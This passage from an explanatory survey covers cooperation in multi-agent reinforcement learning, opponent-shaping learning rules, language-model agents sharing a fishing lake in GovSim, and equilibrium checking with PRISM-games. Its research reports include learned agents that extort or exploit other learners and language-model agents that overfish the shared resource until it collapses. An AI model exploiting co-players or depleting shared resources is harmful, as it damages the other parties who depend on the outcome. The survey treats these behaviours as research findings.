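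| Game | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 1,260 | 1,780 | 1,310 | 970 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 |

In Gift Refinement, tokens become more valuable when an agent gives them away. Agents do best with a common reward in Harvest and Gift Refinement, but in Cleanup they do better with partial sharing, although returns varied a lot between runs. With a common reward, an agent gets the same reward as the others whether or not it works, and it can't easily tell which of its own actions helped.

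Aiming for equality is not a safe substitute, because agents are also equal when the field is empty and none of them earns anything. When Guo and colleagues rewarded agents for earning about as much as the average of the others, the return in open Harvest was only 68, no better than with selfish agents.

These results are useful to a designer who controls all the agents. They are much less informative about agents with different owners, because the trained agents are playing a game with new payoffs and have not found a cooperative equilibrium of the original game. In Cleanup, an owner would gain by quietly restoring its agent's selfish reward. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their "guilty" agents, which dislike being ahead, are easy to exploit.

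### Learning rules that account for the other's learning

A different approach keeps the rewards and changes how agents learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, start from the observation that an ordinary policy gradient learner treats the other player as fixed. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the other player is about to take a learning step of its own. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the numbers that determine the two strategies, player 1 improves

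V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

and η is the size of the other player's step. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, player 1's update gets an extra term, which is η times the product of two effects: how much a change in player 2's strategy matters to player 1, and how much player 1's strategy changes the direction in which player 2 learns.

In a small example, the resource is always rich and players are scored by their long-run average payoffs. Player 2 restrains with probability q. Player 1 restrains with probability c after player 2 restrained and d after player 2 overused. The slope of player 2's payoff with respect to q is 2(c − d) − 1, so player 2 learns to restrain more only if c exceeds d by more than 1/2. Suppose all three probabilities start at 1/2. An ordinary learner in player 1's position has slopes of −0.5 for both c and d, because restraint lowers player 1's payoff by 1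 and each case comes up half the time. LOLA adds 4η to the slope for c and subtracts 4η from the slope for d. With η = 0.25, the slopes become +0.5 and −1.5, and player 1 moves towards tit-for-tat.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of ordinary learners mostly ended in mutual defection, while pairs of LOLA learners ended up playing tit-for-tat. The basic version of LOLA needs to know the other player's parameters and payoffs, but another version estimates the other player's strategy from its actions.

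When two LOLA learners face each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" and notes that LOLA can push players away from stable outcomes they have already reached. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) adds that LOLA looks only one learning step ahead and relies on noisy second derivatives. A later method called M-FOS avoids these problems by treating the whole learning process as a game. In its version for small games, this is a stochastic game in which the state is the current pair of strategies and an action is the choice of one's next strategy. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) also avoids higher derivatives, and its agents learn about each other from long records of past play.

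Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced the idea to a short formula. An action's advantage A is how much better it is for a player than that player's average in the same state. Player 1 learns as if its advantage were

A₁ + βδ · (discounted sum of player 1's past advantages) · A₂,

where β sets the strength of the effect. Take βδ = 0.5 and an action that costs player 1 one unit and gives player 2 three. If player 1's past advantages add up to 2, the result is −1 + 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 2, and the action becomes more likely. If they add up to −2, the result is −4. Player 1 thus learns to be kind when things have gone well and unkind when they have not. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's update has a similar form, and that their own extra term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026)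 gives the version for more players, which adds up the term over all the others.

In the experiments, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, where picking up a coin of the other player's colour adds 1 to a player's own reward and subtracts 3 from the other's, they cooperated with each other and did not let a constant defector exploit them. The method still needs the other player's rewards during training.

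In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that agents don't need a special learning rule to cooperate. Their agents are sequence models, which choose each action based on the full record of the current game. Each agent played half its training games against another learner and half against a random memory-one strategy, without being told which it was facing. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but agents learned to defect if they trained only against other learners or were told at the start whom they were playing.

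Weis and colleagues traced the mechanism in three steps:

1. An agent that trains against many random strategies learns to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and play a best reply.
2. A new agent that trains against this one learns to extort it, by behaving so that the best reply is to cooperate on unfair terms.
3. Two extorting agents that then train against each other push each other into cooperating more, until both mostly cooperate.

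The third step is the surprising one, and the experiment supports it directly because the two agents began with the extorting strategies from step 2. But each game lasted exactly 100 rounds, and in a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, every equilibrium leads to defection throughout, as in the backward calculation for the shared-resource game. Weis and colleagues treat 100 rounds as a stand-in for an endless game. This works as long as their small networks don't learn to exploit the ending, which larger networks might do.

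### Partners from outside the training group

Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only among themselves. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced Melting Pot, a benchmark with about 85 test scenarios, to check for this. Researchers train a population in a game by any method, then place some of its members in the same game with bots they have never met. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents should already know the game, so that a bad result can be attributed to the unfamiliar bots rather than to unfamiliar rules. High returns in Harvest among agents that trained together, like those in the table above, don't show how well the agents would do with unfamiliar bots. Duque and colleagues report that their results on Melting Pot's open version of Harvest were the best at the time of their paper. Their experiment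 is one of the few tests of such a learning rule in a game where the resource changes.

A tournament by Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, shows how much the opponent matters. They trained a network to serve as the learning rule instead of deriving one. After each match of 20 rounds, the network takes the agent's own record of the match as input and adjusts the agent's strategy. It has no access to the opponent's strategy, payoffs or learning rule. The agent starts from a random strategy and plays 50 matches against the same opponent.

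In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner facing this agent ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent cooperated in 16.4%. Lee and colleagues tested whether the agent's final strategy alone explained this by having it play that strategy unchanged from the first match. The ordinary learner then cooperated only 14.1% of the time. The agent therefore exploited the learner through the way it changed its strategy over the matches. Two copies of the agent cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds.

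Copies cooperate with each other partly because of how the designers trained them. Self-play made up 40% of the initial training, and in those games each copy's score was the average of both players' payoffs. The agents learned to exploit ordinary learners without this kind of built-in incentive.

Against other methods the results were mixed. The new rule had the highest average score in the prisoner's dilemma although it lost six of its eight pairings, because the score counts payoffs and not wins. Beating someone by 2.10 to 1.30 is worth less than cooperating for 3 each. In Chicken, where two players who both refuse to swerve get 0, it met two methods that never swerve. It refused to yield as well, and most of those rounds ended in a crash. (It had trained only on the prisoner's dilemma.)

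| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt | Coin Game | Mean of five games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' rule | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| SHAPER | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| M-FOS | 0.58 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Ordinary learner | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

In each game, the best entrant scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The fifth game is matching pennies. Advantage Alignment is missing because Lee and colleagues' version of it failed their reproduction checks, so its published results deserve some caution until someone else reproduces them.

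Only the Coin Game has an environment that changes with play, and there the discovered rule became an ordinary policy gradient and stopped shaping the other agents. Lee and colleagues leave Harvest and Cleanup to future work. Most of the evidence for these learning rules therefore comes from repeated games with a single state, which lack the distinctive feature of stochastic games, that actions can change the state.

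### Language models sharing a lake

Language models can play a shared-resource game without being trained on it. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone caught, and discuss what to do next. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. A run lasts at most 12 months and ends early if the stock falls below 5 tons.

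Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times each with a lake, a pasture and a polluted river. All five agents in a run used the same model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months | Average total per agent |
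|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 9.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 (40.0%) | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 3 of 15 (20.0%) | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 (6.7%) | 3.9 | 31.5 |

The eight other models in the main comparison never sustained the resource for 12 months, and most of them used it up in the first month. Sharing the sustainable catch equally for all 12 months would give each agent a total of 120. The order of the top three models means little because there were so few runs and neighbouring models differ by only one.

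These agents may have failed because they were selfish or because they reasoned badly. If the other four each take 10 tons, a fifth agent can take the remaining 60 and end the game. That equals six months of fair shares, so the agent gets more this way than by sharing to the end only if fewer than six months are left. A selfish agent that trusted the others would have no reason to do this in the first month, but an agent that expected them to take everything might, because its own restraint would then save nothing.

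Separate tests point to poor reasoning. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch with no group discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on this question sustained the resource for longer. Wording also affected the results, since models did better with the lake than with the pasture or the river, even though all three scenarios have the same arithmetic.

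Removing discussion increased overuse by about 22% among the four models that had survived in more than 10% of runs. Nothing the agents said was binding, so discussion could help only by informing them or by changing what they expected of each other. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable one.

Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory, telling it that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Survival time rose by four months on average. They describe this as "what if everybody did that?" moral reasoning. But the sentence also gives the sustainable limit, which many of the models couldn't work out, so the experiment doesn't show whether the moral reasoning or the number caused the improvement.

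Cooperation was less robust when a newcomer joined. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs lasting the full 12 months fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the average total per agent fell from 66.0 to 34.8. In some runs the group persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The newcomer was the same model with different instructions, so this is a milder test than meeting an unfamiliar agent in Melting Pot.

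*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the original results, including the advantage of larger models. However, the 53.3% is a record for models from 2024, so we shouldn't read it as a limit on what language models can do. Even *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tests whether relationships between agents change how they share, uses GPT-4.1, Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, all well behind the strongest models of its year.

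Newer studies mostly change GovSim's rules. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes the discussion and the sentence about what happens if everyone takes too much. Its agents see the current stock and all past catches, and they choose simultaneously. Among this section's environments with a changing resource, this is the closest to a fully observed concurrent stochastic game, with the stock as the state and the five catches as the joint action. Ordinary GovSim adds free conversation, which the standard model can represent only if we treat messages as actions. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) gives the agents unequal rights by entitling one of them to take everything that is left.

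*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets the five agents write and vote on rules that the simulation carries out. Such a rule changes the game, unlike a promise made in discussion. When fish were abundant, rule-making raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which all five agents survived. Under fatal scarcity the advantage disappeared. In the harshest version the lake can't feed all five agents, so no agreement to fish less could have saved them all.

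## Checking designed systems with model checkers

Watching agents play a game thousands of times shows how they usually behave but can miss rare failures. The designer of a drone controller or a network protocol may need a result that covers every possible run, which probabilistic model checking aims to provide. We describe the system as a game and the requirement as a formula, and a program computes whether some of the agents can guarantee the requirement. The program can also return a strategy that does so.

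The main tool for concurrent games is PRISM-games. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) describes its extension from turn-based games to games with simultaneous moves. A user writes the game as a short program in which each player controls some variables, such as a robot's position. Each command in the program specifies when an action is available and how likely its possible effects are. PRISM-games then uses the program to build every state that play can reach.

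### Stating a requirement

Requirements for PRISM-games are written in rPATL, short for "probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards". Suppose two robots are crossing a grid, each towards its own goal. One possible requirement is

⟨⟨robot1⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [ ¬crash U≤10 goal1 ].

The double brackets enclose the agents who must bring about the result, ¬ means "not", and U≤10 means "until, within 10 steps". The formula means that robot 1 has a strategy that, whatever robot 2 does, gives it a probability of at least 0.9 of reaching its goal within 10 steps without crashing on the way. If we write "max=?" in place of "≥0.9", the program returns the highest probability that robot 1 can guarantee. The requirement is zero-sum because it treats robot 2 as an opponent.

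A second kind of formula gives each side its own goal:

⟨⟨robot1 : robot2⟩⟩ max≥2 ( P[ F goal1 ] + P[ ¬crash U≤10 goal2 ] ).

F means "eventually", and the colon separates the two sides. The formula is true if the robots have a welfare-optimal Nash equilibrium (one with the highest total payoff) in which the two probabilities add up to at least 2. Neither probability can exceed 1, so both robots must succeed with probability 1.

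Each side can be a coalition of several agents, which the program treats as a single player. Formulas can also limit expected totals, such as the number of steps or the energy used.

### Solving a table at every state

A small example, adapted from one by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, shows how the program checks each kind of formula. Two users share a radio channel for two time slots. Each has one message to send and enough energy for one attempt. A user who transmits alone succeeds. If both transmit in the same slot, there is a 0.5 probability that both messages get through and a 0.5 probability that both are lost.

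For the zero-sum version, we want the highest probability of success that user 1 can guarantee. We work backwards from the last slot. If both users still have their energy then, user 1 transmits, and user 2 can reduce the probability of success to 0.5 by transmitting too. In the first slot, user 1's chances are therefore

| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 transmits | 0.5 | 1 |
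| User 1 waits | 1 | 0.5 |

The bottom left entry is 1 because user 2 has no energy left to interfere in the second slot. A linear program gives the value of this table, 0.75, which user 1 guarantees by choosing its action with a fair coin. If user 2 could see user 1's choice before acting, user 1 could guarantee only 0.5.

Now suppose each user cares only about sending their own message. Both users' payoffs are then the probabilities in the table, and there are three equilibria. In two, one user transmits first and the other second, and both succeed for certain. In the third, both toss a coin and each succeeds with probability 0.75. PRISM-games picks one of the first two because their total payoff is highest. To find all the equilibria, it passes the conditions for an equilibrium to a constraint solver, rules out each solution it gets, and repeats until none are left.

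The program applies this step to every state, using the results for the possible next states. Once one player's goal can no longer be affected, for example because a robot has arrived, the program assumes that both players work towards the other's goal. This is consistent with equilibrium because the robot that has arrived is indifferent, but being indifferent also means it has no incentive to help.

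### Exact results, approximations and excluded games

If every goal has a time limit, working backwards gives exact values. Otherwise, PRISM-games uses value iteration and stops when the estimates barely change. This stopping rule puts no bound on the error. For goals without a time limit, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also checked the equilibrium strategies afterwards, and in all their case studies no player could gain by deviating.

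The method excludes some games because the estimates might oscillate forever. For zero-sum formulas, this affects only some games in which players collect both positive and negative rewards until they reach a target. The restriction is stricter when the two sides have separate goals without time limits, because every combination of strategies must then settle each goal with probability 1. The two radio users fail this condition if they have no deadline, because both could wait forever. Hide-or-run also fails it, because the runner could stay behind the hill indefinitely while the opponent keeps the snowball.

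*Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making*, a survey of this work by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), describes "welfare-optimal" equilibria as only locally optimal. The program picks the best equilibrium of each state's table, given its current estimates of the future. In the shared-resource game, this misses the good equilibrium. If play stops with probability 0.1 after each stage, which has the same effect as δ = 0.9, the estimates start at 0 and stay there, as they did when we worked backwards from a fixed last stage. Yet the players have an equilibrium worth 10 each. A low total from this method therefore doesn't prove that the agents cannot do better.

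### Correlated equilibria and fairness

Finding every Nash equilibrium becomes very slow with more than two players. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, therefore added correlated equilibria, which a linear program can find. It has one variable p for the probability of each joint action and maximises the expected total payoff. For every player and every pair of actions a and a′, it requires

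Σ p(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

where u is that player's payoff and the sum runs over the other players' joint choices b. This means that a player told to choose a does not expect to gain by choosing a′ instead.

In tests on one-shot games with three players and four actions each, finding the best Nash equilibrium took up to 598.5 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for the best correlated equilibrium. With eight players and two actions each, the Nash calculation exceeded its 30-minute limit, while finding the best correlated equilibrium took 0.3 seconds.

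The same paper gives designers a way to find the fairest equilibrium, the one with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoffs. In one example, three cars meet at a junction. Cars 1 and 3 can cross together, but either would collide with car 2. A car gets 5 for crossing safely and −5 for giving way, and each gets −10 if all three wait.

| Criterion | Payoffs in the Nash equilibrium | Payoffs in the correlated equilibrium |
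|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 5, −5, 5 | 5, −5, 5 |
| Smallest gap | −9.3, −9.9, −9.3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The fairest correlated equilibrium uses a shared coin toss, like a traffic light, to decide who crosses. Without a shared signal, the cars almost always wait in the fairest equilibrium, so their outcomes are nearly equal but bad.

Fairness can also have little effect on the total. When users take turns to send packets over a shared channel, the equilibrium with the best total always favours whoever goes first. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that a fair shared signal gave all users the same expected waiting time and changed the total by less than 2%.

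### Robots, investors and unpaid services

In the robot case study, two robots start in opposite corners of a grid and swap places. Each move drifts into a neighbouring direction with probability 0.25. If robot 2 is treated as an opponent, robot 1 can guarantee reaching its goal without a crash with probability 0.912 on a 5-by-5 grid and 0.958 on a 20-by-20 grid. If both robots follow an equilibrium, each succeeds with probability 1, because they have time to avoid each other. Part of this gain comes from dropping the assumption that robot 2 works against robot 1, which is very pessimistic because a real second robot would seldom try to cause a crash.

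With a tight deadline, identical robots may need to take different routes. On grids with an odd number of cells per side, the robots risk meeting in the middle if both take the diagonal. In the best equilibrium for some deadlines, one takes the diagonal and the other takes a longer route, which gives them unequal chances of arriving in time.

A study of a futures market shows the effect of modelling moves as simultaneous. Two investors decide each month whether to invest, and they earn less if they cash in their shares in the same month. A third player, the market, can bar investors, though not in the first month or twice in a row. In a turn-based model over three months, the first investor can guarantee an expected profit of 3.75 by investing immediately. With simultaneous moves, the first investor can guarantee about 4.33 by investing in the first month with probability about 0.49, because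 the second investor can no longer see this decision and copy it to reduce the first one's profit. With a single investor, simultaneous moves make no difference, because the market can already work out when investing is best.

Turn-based models can also hide a weakness. In a model of online services, providers warn each other about users who don't pay. If the model is turn-based, requests take place one at a time, so the warnings arrive before the next request. The concurrent model allows a user to contact several providers at once and obtain more services without paying.

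The table gives times for some of the largest models that Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested, in minutes.

| Model | States | Zero-sum goal | Separate goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 16-by-16 grid, fewest expected steps | 65,026 | 1.7 | 55 |
| Robots, 24-by-24 grid, arrival within 24 steps | 330,626 | 3.9 | 29 |
| Investors, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 53 | – |
| Packets on a shared channel | 3,334,681 | 69 | 47 |

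The number of states doesn't reliably predict the running time, which also depends on how many actions the agents can choose from in each state. In the packet model, users are usually waiting and have no choice to make, so most of the tables have a single entry. In the robot model, each robot has up to three actions in almost every state, so the tables are usually larger.

All these models have finitely many states, but the 2022 survey also describes an extension to agents that perceive a continuous environment through neural networks. In its main example, two aircraft each use networks that advise the pilot to climb or descend. Equilibrium strategies brought the aircraft to a safe separation sooner than seemed possible from a zero-sum analysis. At the time, the extension existed only as prototype software.

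### When the probabilities are uncertain

The probability that a robot drifts off course is usually an estimate, and a guarantee based on it may fail if the estimate is wrong. In January 2026, He and Parker introduced a method that replaces each uncertain probability with an interval. An imaginary player called nature chooses probabilities within the intervals, separately for every state and joint action, to make the result as bad as possible.

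In a zero-sum game, nature has the same objective as the opponent, so we can merge the two and get an ordinary two-player game. After each joint action, play passes through an extra state in which nature chooses the probabilities. We only need to include the finitely many extreme choices that the intervals allow, so the game stays finite.

The program doesn't need to build these extra states. Before solving a state's table, it shifts as much probability as possible for each joint action towards the next states with the lowest values. For example, if the two radio users' simultaneous transmissions get through with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, nature picks 0.4, and user 1's guarantee falls from 0.75 to 0.7. He and Parker prove that the result is the same whether nature chooses before or after the players move.

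When the two players have separate goals, nature becomes a third player that minimises their total payoff. The two players then need a robust equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies that remains an equilibrium for every choice nature could make. One may not exist, even if the game has an equilibrium for every choice of probabilities. Suppose a player can take a safe action that succeeds with probability 0.5 or a risky one that succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The safe action has the better worst case, but the risky one is better if its true probability is 0.6. No strategy is optimal at both 0.4 and 0.6, so there is no robust equilibrium.

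The program therefore finds equilibria against the nature player and then filters them. For each one, it calculates the most either player could gain by deviating under the probabilities that favour the deviation. It discards the equilibrium if this gain is above a small tolerance, and stops early if no equilibria are left.

He and Parker tested the method on existing PRISM-games case studies, widening each uncertain probability by a small amount in both directions, usually 0.01. For zero-sum goals, it took at most about twice as long as ordinary checking, even with more than two million states. It was sometimes faster, because value iteration converged in fewer steps. Checking took much longer when the agents had separate goals. For two robots trying to cross a 12-by-12 grid within 12 steps, the time rose from 9 seconds to 48 minutes. The sum of their probabilities of success fell by almost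 a fifth, from 0.49 to 0.40, because the uncertainty of one percentage point per move adds up along the route.

### Templates instead of single strategies

PRISM-games returns one strategy for each requirement, so a designer who adds a requirement later may have to start again. Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, instead compute a set of winning strategies described by simple local rules. Players in their games can randomise, but the transitions are not random. A strategy wins if it meets the goal with probability 1. The goals are to stay within safe states, to visit certain states infinitely often, or to stay among certain states from some point on. PRISM-games does not support the last two goals.

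A template combines up to three kinds of rule:

- **Safety:** never choose certain actions.
- **Live groups:** give certain actions positive probability, so that the opponent cannot block progress forever.
- **Co-live actions:** limit the total probability of certain actions over time, so that the player eventually stops choosing them.

In Left-or-Right, for example, the thrower doesn't need a fair coin. Throwing left with probability 0.9 each time also leads to a hit eventually, whatever the opponent does. If the opponent turns out to stand on the left 80% of the time, this bias raises the chance of a hit per throw from 0.5 to 0.74. If the opponent then changes habits, each throw still hits with probability at least 0.1, so the thrower can adapt during play without losing the guarantee.

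To combine two requirements, we keep only the strategies that satisfy both templates. This fails if the templates conflict, for instance if one requires an action that the other rules out. Even then, a strategy that meets both requirements may exist. Anand and colleagues report that conflicts were rare in their tests.

### Size, selection and trust

Santos (2020), in *Automatic Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Zero-sum and Equilibria Properties*, calls scalability one of the main bottlenecks of model checking. In the robot example, two robots on a 24-by-24 grid produce about 330,000 states, and a third would raise this to about 190 million, far more than in any of the models above. Adding actions also makes checking harder. With 16 actions per player, a single table has more than four billion combinations of actions that the players might mix between.

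Merging agents into coalitions keeps the number of players small, but it assumes that the members coordinate perfectly. If we merge two of three radio users, we learn little about three users who each act alone.

The choice among equilibria can also be arbitrary. If several equilibria have the same total, PRISM-games picks the one that is best for player 1, and then the one that is best for player 2. The order in which the designer lists two identical robots can therefore decide which one gets the better route. If separate companies compute strategies for their own robots and list the two robots in different orders, both robots may take the diagonal.

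A zero-sum guarantee requires only the named agents to follow their strategies, but an equilibrium requires everyone to do so. Suppose the radio users agree that user 1 will transmit first and user 2 second, so that both are certain to succeed. This is an equilibrium, so user 1 has nothing to gain by waiting. But if user 1's device is faulty and waits anyway, both transmit in the last slot, and user 2's chance of success falls to 0.5. User 2 could have guaranteed a 0.75 chance by ignoring the agreement and tossing a coin.
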